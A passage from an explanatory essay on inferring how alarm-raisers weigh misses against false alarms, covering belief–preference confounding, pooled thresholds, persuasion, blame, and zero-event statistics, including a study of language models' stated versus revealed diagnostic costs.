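If the shepherd boy cries wolf at every rustle, he may dread losing sheep, or he may think wolves are more common than they are. Either would make him act on weaker evidence, so the villagers couldn't tell which it was from his cries alone. The estimates of K so far have mostly relied on the warner's beliefs being accurate. Without that assumption, the record gives a single number that combines the warner's beliefs and values.

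### How the estimate mixes belief and preference

Suppose a warner reads its evidence correctly, but its prior odds of the event are m times the true odds. Its beliefs are accurate if m is 1, and it overestimates the danger if m is above 1.

1. The true odds before any evidence are f/(1 − f), so the warner starts from m × f/(1 − f).
2. It raises an alarm when the evidence brings those odds above 1/K. At the cut-off, where the likelihood ratio is β, β × m × f/(1 − f) = 1/K.
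3. An analyst who assumes accurate beliefs leaves out m and calculates K as (1 − f)/(fβ).
4. Substituting the β from step 2 gives

estimated K = m × true K.

The estimate for the invented record was 8.4. All four boys in the table would have produced that record.

| Share of nights on which the boy expects a wolf | m | True K | Chance of a wolf, as he sees it, at his cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 1/4 | 34 | 3% |
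| 5% (accurate) | 1 | 8.4 | 11% |
| 17% | 4 | 2.1 | 32% |
| 31% | 8.4 | 1 | 50% |

The boy in the last row thinks a false alarm is as bad as a missed wolf, and cries only when he thinks a wolf is more likely than not. The boy in the first row is too confident that the sheep are safe. He would accept 34 false alarms to avoid one miss, but to an outsider he looks only a quarter as worried as he is.

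A longer record wouldn't help tell the four boys apart, because they act identically every night. The sensitivity d′ wouldn't help either, because a mistaken base rate doesn't change it. The counts limit only the product m × K, which they put between 1.5 and 89, so if m could be anything from 1/4 to 4, K could be anything from about 0.4 to 356.

The boys would behave differently if someone told them the true base rate and they believed it. Over another 1,000 nights, the first boy would raise about 210 alarms, the second 100 and the third 46. One way to separate a warner's beliefs from its preferences is therefore to correct the beliefs and watch what changes.

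For a warner that acts on a cut-off, m is the odds it believes in a borderline case divided by the true odds in that case, whether the error comes from the base rate or something else. The Australian airport forecasters, when told to act at a probability of 0.117, would have acted at a real probability of 0.07. Their m was therefore about 1.8, so an airline's K of 7.6 would have looked like 13.

Reading too much into the evidence can make a warner look either more or less worried about misses than he is, depending on his K. Suppose a boy squares every likelihood ratio, so that he treats tracks three times as probable with a wolf as without one as if they were nine times as probable. If his K is 8.4, he cries wolf at a ratio of 1.5 instead of 2.3, and an analyst would estimate his K at 12.6. If his K is 34, the same mistake makes him demand stronger evidence than he should, and the estimate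 falls to 25. Both estimates move towards 19, the value of K at which β is 1. Reading too little into the evidence would move them away from 19.

### Weak evidence and shifting thresholds

Low skill and inconsistency can also produce a poor record, but they affect the estimates differently. The table gives the expected results for four warners over 1,000 nights with 50 wolves. The first three have a true K of 8.4. The fourth acts on a K of 2.1 on half the nights and 34 on the other half, chosen at random.

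| Warner | Hits | False alarms | Estimated d′ | Estimated K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and consistent | 40 | 60 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Overestimates the odds fourfold | 46 | 164 | 2.4 | 34 |
| Has weaker evidence | 29 | 93 | 1.5 | 8.4 |
| Changes its threshold | 38 | 90 | 2.0 | 10 |

The warner with weaker evidence makes more errors of both kinds, but the estimate of K is still right if that warner chooses the best cut-off for its evidence. The inconsistent warner has evidence as good as the first warner's, but an analyst who saw only the totals would think the inconsistent warner was slightly worse at spotting wolves and had a steady K of 10, a value it never used.

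The last row could equally describe two forecasters with different thresholds who share the work. Feng and colleagues show that the same distortion can arise with a single doctor whose threshold depends on features of the case. Varying the threshold needn't be a mistake. A boy might reasonably cry wolf more readily when the flock includes lambs, but his pooled record would still make him look less skilled than he is.

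Pooling also makes the limits calculated from the counts unreliable, although they otherwise need few assumptions. The fourth warner's totals put K between 2.4 (90 false alarms for 38 hits) and 72 (860 correct silences for 12 misses). That range excludes 2.1, the value of K for half of the warner's decisions.

An agency's estimated K can change even if each forecaster's K stays the same. If the forecaster with a K of 2.1 started working three quarters of the shifts, the pooled estimate would fall from 10 to 6. The tornado record pools decisions from more than 120 offices, so the fall in the Weather Service's K after 2012 could partly reflect a change in who issued the warnings. Separate records for each forecaster would show whether this happened, if each had issued enough warnings.

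### Warners who face the same cases

Forecasters' separate records are also hard to compare, because one forecaster may warn more often than another due to a lower threshold, poorer evidence or more dangerous cases. Assigning cases by chance can rule out the last explanation. For example, if patients go to whichever doctor is on duty, about the same proportion of each doctor's patients should be sick.

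*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) uses this kind of quasi-random assignment to study radiologists. It notes that standard approaches attribute differences between people who face similar cases to preferences alone. Its framework also allows diagnostic skill to vary, and it shows that the data can partially identify both skill and preferences, narrowing the possible values of each without necessarily settling on one.

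In an invented example, two radiologists each read 1,000 randomly assigned X-rays, including 50 from patients with pneumonia. The first diagnoses pneumonia in 100 patients, correctly in 40 cases, and so misses 10. The second diagnoses it in 150 patients, but catches only 35 of the 50 cases and misses 15. If he were as skilled as the first and only more afraid of missing a case, he should catch about 44 and miss about 6.

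A lower threshold can't explain why he both diagnoses more patients and misses more of the sick ones. The equal-spread formulas give a d′ of 1.7 for him and 2.4 for her, and a K of 11 for him and 8.4 for her. An analyst who saw only how many diagnoses each made and assumed equal skill would have put his K at about 18.

Random assignment gives the two radiologists the same base rate, but they may still hold different beliefs about it, so it doesn't separate beliefs from values. One radiologist's K of 11 could come from a true K of 8.4 and a belief that the odds of pneumonia are 1.3 times what they actually are.

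### Finding mistaken beliefs when the costs are unknown

We can sometimes show, without knowing a warner's K, that its beliefs are wrong. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) works out when this is possible. He looks for decisions that no single threshold could explain.

Suppose the boy guards the same sheep on windy and calm nights. On windy nights, a wolf comes 15% of the times he stays silent, so if his beliefs are accurate, his threshold is at least 15%. On calm nights, a wolf comes 10% of the times he raises the alarm, so his threshold must be below 10%. No threshold satisfies both limits. Whatever he thinks a sheep is worth, he could do better by raising the alarm more often on windy nights and less often on calm ones, so he must be misjudging how the chance of a wolf depends on the wind.

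The argument needs two conditions, and Rambachan proves that without either of them the test may never be able to find a mistake.

- **Some feature of the cases must affect the warner's beliefs but not its costs.** If the sheep were worth more on calm nights, the boy might rationally use a lower threshold then. When every visible feature is allowed to affect the costs, a different threshold for each kind of case can explain almost any pattern of decisions.
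- **The analyst must know something about the outcomes that the decisions hide.** A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come to court. If every jailed defendant might have fled, the judge might have had perfect private information.

Rambachan applied the test to New York City judges' pretrial release decisions from 2008 to 2013. Detention is the alarm, and a miss is a released defendant who fails to appear in court. He dealt with the hidden outcomes by using the courts' roughly random assignment of cases to judges.

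Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of a group of defendants and 20% of those released fail to appear. That is 18 failures for every 100 defendants, and releasing the other 10 could add at most 10 more, for a total of 28. A strict judge with similar cases releases 60 of every 100, of whom 9 fail to appear. Between 9 and 19 of the 40 she jails would therefore have failed if released, which is at most 48%. If more than 48% of the defendants she releases from some other group fail to appear, and the two groups differ only in ways that shouldn't affect her costs, she has ranked them wrongly.

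By this test, at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting who would fail to appear. Their beliefs about risk varied too little between defendants with low-risk records and those with high-risk records. Rambachan repeated the test under several assumptions about which features of a defendant, such as race, could affect how a judge weighed the two kinds of error. A judge who failed the test could still have judged the risk correctly but cared about a feature that Rambachan had ruled out.

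The method can also measure how beliefs differ between groups. Since the estimated K is m times the true K, dividing the estimates for two groups with the same true K leaves only the ratio of their m's. If the boy's estimated K were 12 on calm nights and 3 on windy ones, he would be overstating the odds of a wolf on calm nights four times as much as on windy nights. The ratio doesn't show whether he is too frightened on calm nights, too relaxed on windy ones or some of both. (Rambachan derives limits on the ratio, because the judges' records give only limits on each threshold.)

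A warner that overestimates every danger by the same factor passes the test. If m is 4 in every group, the boy behaves exactly like someone with accurate beliefs and a K four times as high, so the groups give consistent results. The test therefore detects errors that differ between cases, but it can't detect uniform exaggeration, which is the error that most closely resembles a fear of misses.

More accurate predictions can correct judges' beliefs but not their values. Rambachan estimates that letting an algorithm decide only the cases at the extremes of predicted risk, where judges erred, would do at least as well as the judges. Replacing the judges entirely could do up to 25% worse in the worst case, depending on how much weight society puts on failures to appear relative to detentions.

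### Asking for the belief

The most direct remedy is to find out what the warner believes. If the boy in the invented record says he expects a wolf on one night in six, his odds are 1 to 5, while the true odds are 1 to 19. That makes m 3.8, and his true K is 8.4/3.8, or 2.2.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied this approach to language models. They tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Newer models have since replaced all three. The models judged descriptions of patients in four tasks: detecting structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants.

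For each patient, the researchers asked a model for the probability of the condition and, separately, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then looked for the penalties that would best explain the decisions, given the probabilities.

Let A be the loss from a false positive, M the loss from a miss and D the loss from deferring, with no loss for correct answers. When the model gives the condition probability p, the expected losses are (1 − p)A for a diagnosis, pM for ruling the condition out and D for deferring. The researchers assumed that the model's chance of choosing each option is proportional to exp(−expected loss), a standard discrete-choice model called the multinomial logit. The model is most likely to choose the option with the lowest expected loss, but it sometimes chooses another.

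Suppose A is 2, M is 6 and D is 1. For a patient with a 40% chance of the condition, the expected loss is 1.2 for diagnosing it, 2.4 for ruling it out and 1 for deferring. The model then gives a 48% chance of deferring, 40% of diagnosing and 12% of ruling out. Diagnosing and ruling out are equally likely when p is A/(A + M), which is 25% here. This is the familiar threshold 1/(1 + K), where K is M/A, or 3. Only the ratios of A, M and D are meaningful, because scaling all three up equally has the same effect as making the choices less random.

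An analyst who allows for randomness in the warner's decisions can still make an estimate when a few of them contradict each other, which would be impossible if the analyst assumed a sharp threshold.

Yamin and colleagues plotted the fitted ratios of miss cost to false-positive cost without listing the values, but one of their robustness checks suggests how large they are. When they averaged five reported probabilities for each patient instead of using one, the median change in the ratio was 0.033, and the median percentage change was 1.9%. That would put a typical ratio near 1.75, although the two medians may come from different tasks or models.

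The researchers also asked the models directly how much worse a miss is than a false positive, first for each condition in general and then for individual patients. All the models tended to state a higher ratio than their decisions implied. The table shows how often each set of ratios, combined with the model's probability, predicted the model's decision.

| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the patient | Costs fitted to decisions | Fitted costs when the prompt included the model's own probability |
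|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 24% | 28% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high | 58% | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% | 95% |

The fitted costs have a built-in advantage because the researchers chose them to match these decisions. High agreement can also reveal little about K. Some models deferred on almost every patient in some tasks, and a deferral cost near zero would predict nearly all of those decisions.

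The wording of the questions weakens the comparison further. The question about costs asked what the relative costs "should be", not which costs the models were using. The question about decisions asked whether the patient was "likely" to have the condition and mentioned no treatment or other consequence. A model that interpreted "likely" as "more likely than not" would act at 50% and appear to have a K of 1, however heavily it weighted missed diagnoses. Part of the gap between stated and fitted costs may therefore come from the difference between the two questions.

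Yamin and colleagues also gave the models specific costs to use and estimated K again. The fitted ratios usually moved towards the target, but they moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 at high reasoning and 25% at minimal reasoning.

The last column of the table points to a more basic problem. The probability a model reports may not be the one it acts on. Repeating the reported probability in the prompt made the models more decisive and substantially changed their apparent preferences (the fitted costs), though it should have changed nothing if they were already acting on that number. Giving them the reference probability, calculated from patient data, was meant to correct only their beliefs, but it had a similar effect. To predict how much this would improve decisions, the researchers corrected the beliefs and kept the fitted costs fixed, but their predictions had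 a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. When they also allowed the costs to change, the correlation rose to 0.75.

The probabilities a model reported also depended on whether the question said how bad each kind of error would be. Adding this information changed the answers by a root-mean-square 0.11 to 0.22, compared with 0.09 to 0.11 when the standard question was repeated. A model's preferences may therefore affect the probabilities it reports, which are supposed to measure its beliefs.

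To check the reported probabilities, the researchers added random errors that shifted them by about 10%. This changed the median cost ratios by no more than 2.5%. They also tested whether knowing the patient's true condition helped to predict a model's decision after accounting for its reported probability. If it did, the model must have used information that its report left out. For every model except Llama, the standard question did better on this test than the one that mentioned costs.

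Neither check would reveal a uniform distortion. Random errors largely cancel out, but if a model always acted on odds four times as high as those it reported, its fitted K would be about four times too high. Its reports could still contain all the information behind its decisions, and higher reports would still go with more diagnoses. The same applies to a human warner who honestly states one probability but acts on another, even without exaggerating on purpose.

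## Warners who allow for their audience

A warner with accurate beliefs may still choose its alarms for their effect on listeners, so the alarms may not reflect how it weighs misses against false alarms. The shepherd boy might cry wolf because he likes company, or keep quiet so that the villagers will believe him next time. In either case, his record depends partly on how the villagers respond, and an outsider who calculates K from it may be measuring their priorities instead of his.

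### Alarms as persuasion

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, but the law makes him report whatever he finds. If his investigation were perfectly accurate, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. He does better with one that incriminates all the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. Such an investigation incriminates 60% of defendants. Half of them are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60%, even though she knows why he investigated that way.

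The same reasoning applies to alarms. Suppose an event happens on 2% of occasions and the warner always foresees it. The audience takes precautions only if it thinks the chance is at least 20%. The warner wants precautions every time, and has committed to a rule the audience knows. Over 1,000 occasions, its best rule works as follows.

1. It sounds the alarm before all 20 events.
2. It adds false alarms until only 20% of its alarms are true. Twenty events can support 20/0.2 = 100 alarms.
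3. It therefore sounds 80 false alarms, choosing at random among the 980 occasions when it knows that nothing will happen.

With any more false alarms, the audience would ignore them all. The table shows the best rule for audiences with different thresholds.

| Audience's threshold | Audience's K | Alarms | False alarms | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| 20% | 4 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
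| 40% | 1.5 | 50 | 30 | 60% |

The warner has the same preferences in every row. Its false-alarm ratio falls from 80% to 60% because the audience becomes harder to persuade, but an outsider who saw the fall might conclude that the warner had become more worried about false alarms.

Here the success ratio equals the audience's threshold, though treating the two as equal is usually a mistake. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is typical of the best persuasion, which leaves the audience just barely willing to act after an alarm and sure that it is safe after a silence. The warner itself has no K, because it prefers a false alarm to a correct silence and so has no loss from false alarms to weigh against misses.

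The audience also does no better with these warnings than it would by ignoring them, because at a cost-loss ratio of 0.2, responding to 100 alarms is as bad as suffering 20 losses.

A warner with imperfect evidence lowers its cut-off until its average alarm only just persuades the audience. With an audience that acts at a 20% chance of danger, the invented warner with a d′ of 2.4 and a base rate of 5% would raise about 234 alarms in 1,000 occasions, 47 of them correct. The equal-spread formulas would then give a K of about 42, far above the audience's K of 4. An outsider could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the warner dreads misses or honestly overestimates the danger.

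### What happens without commitment

All of this depends on the warner keeping to its rule. Suppose it can sound the alarm whenever it likes, without penalty, and the audience can't check what it saw. On a safe day it will always want to sound one more alarm. The audience knows this, so people learn nothing from an alarm, still put the chance at 2%, and never act. The warner's false-alarm ratio might then be 98%, but this reflects only the base rate, so we can't infer anyone's threshold from it.

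Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that the assumption that a sender is held to a procedure is weaker than it looks, because laws, contracts and public registration of medical trials can all do this. They also prove that the outcome is the same if the sender can hide what it found, as long as the audience knows how it investigated and can verify whatever it says. A weather service with a published warning rule comes close to meeting these conditions, but someone who warns from private judgement does not.

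Reputation can partly replace a binding rule, but it makes the record harder to interpret. *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, a study prompted by the World Health Organization's pandemic alerts, models an agency that receives private information about repeated threats and has to persuade someone else to prepare. The agency's reputation is how accurate that person believes its information to be. The agency plays threats down when its reputation is low, sometimes exaggerates them when its reputation is high, and reports everything it knows only in between. An outsider who assumed a fixed threshold would therefore mistake a change in the agency's reputation for a change in its values.

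### Holding back so that people keep listening

A warner that cares only about its users may also use a different threshold from theirs. Roulston and Smith extend the cost-loss model to villagers who respond less often when more of the alarms are false. Let q be the chance that they respond to an alarm, and let c be their cost-loss ratio. An alarm at probability p then costs them qC + (1 − q)pL on average, because they don't respond to every alarm.

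To find the best threshold t, Roulston and Smith first assume that every probability from 0 to 100% is equally common. The average cost, as a fraction of L, is

1/2 + qc(1 − t) − q(1 − t²)/2.

The first term is the loss without any protection, the second is the cost of responding and the third is the loss that responding prevents. If q doesn't depend on t, the cost is lowest when t equals c, as in the ordinary model. But a higher threshold means fewer false alarms, so Roulston and Smith try the simplest rule that rewards caution, q = t. Setting the derivative to zero gives 3t² − 4ct + 2c − 1 = 0, and therefore

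t = [2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)]/3.

For the wolf prices, c is 0.1 and the best threshold is 0.59. The table shows the average cost per night, which would be $300 if nobody ever responded.

| Villagers and boy | Threshold | Chance of a response | Cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers always respond | 10% | 100% | $57 |
| Response depends on false alarms, boy ignores this | 10% | 10% | $276 |
| Response depends on false alarms, boy allows for it | 59% | 59% | $199 |

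The boy in the last row is doing his best for villagers whose K is 9. An outsider who correctly worked out his threshold would calculate a K of 0.7 and conclude that he thought a false alarm worse than a lost flock. Naive inference therefore understates this boy's concern about misses, whereas it overstated the persuader's.

In this version, wolves come on half of all nights, far more often than most hazards occur. Roulston and Smith also try distributions in which high probabilities are rare, and set q equal to t raised to a power λ, where a larger λ means users are less patient with false alarms. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, fairly patient users (λ of about 0.2) and an almost even spread of probabilities, the best threshold is about 0.30. Using it instead of 0.01 cuts the average cost by more than half. The naive estimate of K from that threshold would be 2.3, while the true value is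 99.

The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, issued early warnings of severe weather at a probability of 60%, which seems much too high for hazards that are cheap to prepare for. Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance could justify this threshold. But for rare events, 60% is the best threshold only if users are very impatient, with a λ of perhaps more than 3. Such users respond only to near-certain warnings, which are scarce, so raising the threshold to 60% cuts their costs by less than 5%, which would give the Met Office little reason to do it.

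### How people respond to false alarms

The model assumes that people stop listening after false alarms, but Roulston and Smith say the relationship between the threshold and compliance is poorly understood. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested it with 240 students, who each played 100 rounds of a cost-loss game. In each round, a student could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss varied from round to round and averaged 50%. Some students saw only this chance, some saw only advice to pay or take the risk, some saw both and some saw neither.

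For half the students, avoiding the risk cost 75 tokens. Their best choice was to take the risk unless the chance of a loss was above 75%, so advice to pay worked like an alarm. Students who saw only the advice followed these alarms 62% of the time, while those who saw only the probability paid in 88% of the same situations. When taking the risk was best, 86% of those who saw the advice made the right choice, compared with 81% of those who saw the probability.

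For the other half, the cost was 25 tokens, so paying was usually sensible and the unusual advice was to take the risk. Students followed that advice 68% of the time, but took the risk 94% of the time when they saw the probability instead. People therefore seem reluctant to change their usual choice because of someone's advice, whether it is an alarm or an all-clear.

Bolton and Katok's regression implies that, at a given point in the game, each earlier wrong forecast cut students' odds of following unusual advice by about 9%, or by about 5% when they could see the probability. In a second study with 118 students, explaining how the advice was calculated made no clear difference to how often they followed it.

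This supports the direction of the effect that Roulston and Smith assume, but not its size. Bolton and Katok's count of "false alarms" also includes losses that came after advice to take the risk, so misses may account for some of the lost trust. The experiment shows that a warner could have a reason to hold back, but it doesn't test whether real warners do, because the advice in the game came from a fixed rule.

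### Blame and targets

A warner also has costs of its own. Suppose the boy counts the villagers' costs as his own ($540 for a miss and $60 for a false alarm). He also expects to be fired for a miss, which he would pay $900 to avoid, and scolded for a false alarm, which he would pay $20 to avoid. His K is then (540 + 900)/(60 + 20), or 18, instead of 9. If the villagers instead forgive misses but humiliate him for false alarms, which he would pay $140 to avoid, his K is 540/(60 + 140), or 2.7, even though he cares about the sheep just as much.

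Keith and Mason's airport forecasters, whose threshold was far below the airline's, may have felt the first kind of pressure. There is more evidence for the second. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants, including local policymakers, legal experts and AI researchers. They found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely but large-scale risks because they expect others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasted resources. People were more reluctant when they would be the only one warning or when the risk was speculative. A low K may therefore reflect how exposed to blame a warner feels.

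Performance targets can have a similar effect. If managers told the invented warner to catch 90% of events, it would have to lower its cut-off until its implied K was about 24. If they told it to keep its false-alarm ratio at 50%, its implied K would be about 4.7. In each case, K is the rate at which the target makes the warner trade false alarms for misses. The managers may have chosen the target because it was a round number, without considering that rate.

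### Whose losses fit the Met Office's warnings?

Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, compared the warnings that would suit users with those that would suit forecasters. They studied rainfall in Devon, England, where the Met Office issues green, yellow, amber or red warnings. They assigned hypothetical losses to a typical user, who pays for precautions and damage, and to a forecaster, who is embarrassed when a warning is too high or too low. The table shows the losses for the lightest of four rainfall categories (under 18 mm in the forecast period) and the heaviest (over 30 mm).

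| Warning | User, lightest rain | User, heaviest rain | Forecaster, lightest rain | Forecaster, heaviest rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Yellow | 4 | 52 | 20 | 70 |
| Amber | 12 | 34 | 50 | 10 |
| Red | 25 | 25 | 70 | 0 |

If red and green were the only warnings and these were the only kinds of weather, the user's K would be (100 − 25)/25, or 3, and the forecaster's would be 100/70, or about 1.4. The forecaster should therefore demand stronger evidence than the user would before issuing a red warning.

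Economou and colleagues estimated the chance of each rainfall category from one winter's forecasts and observations, then worked out which warning had the lowest expected loss. A red warning was best for the user in the three highest of their eight forecast categories, but it was never best for the forecaster. After the most extreme forecast, for example, their data imply a 40% chance of the heaviest rain and a 28% chance of the lightest. The user's expected loss is then 25 with a red warning and 26 with an amber one, while the forecaster's is 30 with red and 20 with amber.

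They compared these rules with an automated tool that suggests warnings to Met Office staff. In the winter of 2013–14, the tool suggested only one red warning. Its warnings resembled those that suited the forecaster, and Economou and colleagues suggest that the tool may not suit risk-averse users.

We can't conclude that the Met Office was protecting its reputation. Both sets of losses are invented, and human forecasters decide which warnings to issue after looking at the tool's suggestions. Economou and colleagues also say that no set of losses makes the tool's rule the best one, so nobody's priorities would fully explain it. The estimated chances are based on little data. In the winter they used, the heaviest rain followed all five forecasts in the top two categories. They added one to every count so that no outcome would appear impossible, which made heavy rain look much less certain because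 there were so few cases. Without that adjustment, the forecaster would also have issued red warnings after those forecasts.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

An audience's response can change the event. If the villagers' shouting drives off a wolf before anyone sees it, they will count a good warning as a false alarm. Some alerts exist mainly to influence behaviour. Basak and Zhou (2025), in *Panics and Early Warnings*, design an alert for crises that panic can cause, such as bank runs. Because people know it will warn them promptly of a real disaster, they can safely wait when there is no alert, and this prevents panic.

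Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2023), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, show how such effects can mislead someone trying to infer a forecaster's preferences. Their forecaster wants only to minimise the average squared error, so he treats errors in both directions alike. A policymaker acts on the forecast, and the forecaster isn't sure how strongly she will react.

In a simplified version, inflation will be 4 points above target if the central bank does nothing. The bank will reduce it by either 0.5 or 1.5 times the forecast excess, with equal probability. A forecast of 2 points is right on average, since inflation will then be 3 points or 1 point above target. But a higher forecast provokes a stronger and less predictable response, so the forecaster does better by forecasting slightly low. With a forecast of 1.88, the average outcome is 2.12, but the mean squared error falls from 1 to 0.94. An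 economist who ignored the feedback would see a systematic bias and conclude that the forecaster was irrational or considered one kind of error worse than the other.

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu point to the US Federal Reserve's staff forecasts of inflation, which have been too high for long periods and too low for others. One economist attributed the reversals to changes in how the Federal Reserve weighed forecasting too high against forecasting too low. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu reply that a change in preferences can explain any change in behaviour after the fact, so it has little predictive power unless the analyst specifies what causes it. They suggest feedback as one of several possible causes of the bias.

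### Telling the motives apart

The same objection applies to any change in K. A better test is to find something that should affect one motive and not another, and predict its effect before looking at the record. The table gives predictions for a warner whose beliefs and evidence stay the same.

| What guides the warner | Protection becomes cheaper for users | People stop blaming it for false alarms | Another sign to look for |
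|---|---|---|---|
| Users' losses | Threshold falls | No change | Users clearly gain by heeding its alarms |
| Its own blame | No change | Threshold falls | It warns more readily when anonymous |
| A wish for action | More alarms, and a larger share are false | No change | Users gain almost nothing by heeding its alarms |
| Fear that users will stop listening | Little change | No change | It uses a lower threshold for users who always respond |
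| A performance target | No change | No change | The rate in the target stays fixed when the base rate changes |

A change in users' costs can help reveal a warner's motives because different motives predict responses of very different sizes. If the villagers' cost-loss ratio falls from 0.1 to 0.05, a boy who only wants to minimise their losses should halve his threshold. In Roulston and Smith's model with q = t, a boy who worries about losing their attention should lower his only from 58.7% to 58.2%. A boy who wants company, and always knows whether there is a wolf, should raise twice as many alarms.

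Changes in penalties are harder to use because other things usually change at the same time. Caviola and colleagues recommend anonymous warning systems for experts, which would remove much of the fear of blame. If experts then warned more often, fear of blame had probably been holding them back, but the increase might also arise because anonymity removes the penalty for careless warnings or attracts different people. The analyst would therefore need to compare the same experts' anonymous and public warnings about the same risks.

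US forecasters raised their threshold for tornado warnings in 2012 after public calls for fewer false alarms. Those calls could have made them fear criticism or fear that people would stop listening. Researchers could separate these explanations by looking at warnings sent to users who respond automatically, such as a factory that shuts down at every alert. Forecasters who feared only that the public would stop listening would have no reason to raise the threshold for the factory, while those who feared criticism would still raise it if the factory's managers complained about needless shutdowns.

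## Few events and unresolved alarms

A warner's record can also be hard to interpret because it contains very few events or nobody knows which alarms were right. With only 20 alarms, for example, chance alone can greatly shift the limits on K.

### When no event has followed an alarm

Suppose the shepherd boy has cried wolf 20 times and no wolf has come. His success ratio so far is zero, which would make K infinite. But if each alarm had a 5% chance of being right, there would still be a 36% chance that all 20 were false.

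A better approach is to find the success ratio S at which a run of 20 failures would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − S)²⁰ = 0.05, so S = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%.

After 20 alarms without an event, the 95% upper limit on the success ratio is 13.9%. An accurate, cost-minimising warner has a threshold t below its true success ratio, so t is below 13.9% and K is at least 0.861/0.139, or 6.2. After 200 alarms without an event, the upper limit is 1.5% and K is at least 66.

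Doctors use a shortcut called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons whose operations have had no complications so far. After n such operations, the upper limit on the complication rate is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. For 20 alarms the rule would give 15%, slightly above the exact figure. The alarms must be independent, but they don't all need to have had the same chance of being right, because the limit also holds for their average chance.

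The same record could come from a warner with no skill. If wolves come one night in 100 and the boy picks 20 nights at random, he has an 82% chance of seeing no wolf on any of them. He has no threshold, so the figure of 6.2 doesn't describe him. A boy with a K of 1 who greatly overestimates the danger could also leave this record. We can conclude that K is at least 6.2 only if we already have reason to think the warner is accurate, and each further false alarm makes his accuracy harder to believe.

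The limit also depends on the statistical method. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, examine the Bayesian approach, in which the analyst starts with a prior distribution over the possible rates and updates it with the data. Several priors are meant to express ignorance, and the choice among them often makes little difference, but it matters a lot when no event has occurred. With no events in 20 trials, the upper 95% limit ranges from almost zero to 13.3%, depending on the prior. A limit of 13.3% would put K at 6.5 or more, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, would put it at about 10 or more.

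Winkler and colleagues recommend using whatever the analyst knows. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the risk. A prior based on the old agent, which harmed 0.15% of patients, lowers that limit to 0.11%.

They also explain why an upper limit makes a poor estimate, even though it seems cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. When the researchers used the rule of three's upper limit as the test's false-positive rate, they calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, about a third of the 5.3% they got with their best estimate of the rate.

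A villager could make a similar mistake by taking 13.9% as the chance that the next alarm is right. If his cost-loss ratio is 0.10, he would then get out of bed. But if he starts with a prior that treats all success ratios as equally likely, the chance is 1 in 22, or 4.5%, and he should stay in bed.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. If ten villages have each had 20 false alarms and no events, the limit for each is 13.9%, and so is the average of the ten. Pooling all 200 alarms gives a limit of 1.5%.

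### What a single event adds

Without events, the hit rate is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. There is also no usable upper limit on K, because that limit is the number of correct silences divided by the number of misses, and no misses have occurred. A longer record of quiet nights doesn't help, because it only lowers the upper limit on the event rate after silence, and capping K requires a lower limit on that rate. After 980 silences without a wolf, we can be 95% sure that the rate is below about 0.3%, but the record would still fit a K of 7 or a K of 7 million.

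The table shows how one event changes the 95% limits for a warner with 20 alarms in 1,000 decision opportunities.

| Record | Hit rate | K is at least | K is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event | Undefined | 6.2 | No limit |
| One event, after an alarm | 100% | 3.6 | No limit |
| One event, after a silence | 0% | 6.2 | About 19,000 |

A single hit lowers the minimum K from 6.2 to 3.6. A single miss gives K a maximum, but it is too high to be of much use. The hit rates in the table are no more informative, since one hit is compatible with a true hit rate as low as 5%, and one miss with a rate as high as 95%.

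### Many alarms about one danger

All these figures assume that the alarms were independent. If the boy cries wolf on 20 nights because he found one set of tracks, and a dog left those tracks, all 20 false alarms come from one mistake.

The table shows the limits after 20 alarms without an event, when the alarms fall into groups that are right or wrong together.

| Separate dangers behind the 20 alarms | Upper limit on the success ratio | K is at least |
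|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 6.2 |
| 10 | 25.9% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 52.7% | 0.9 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.05 |

With four separate dangers, we can no longer say that the warner thinks a miss is worse than a false alarm. Alarms that share only part of their evidence fall between these rows. The same caution applies when several warners repeat the same evidence, since 20 people who saw the same tracks haven't tested 20 separate claims.

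### Warnings of very rare events

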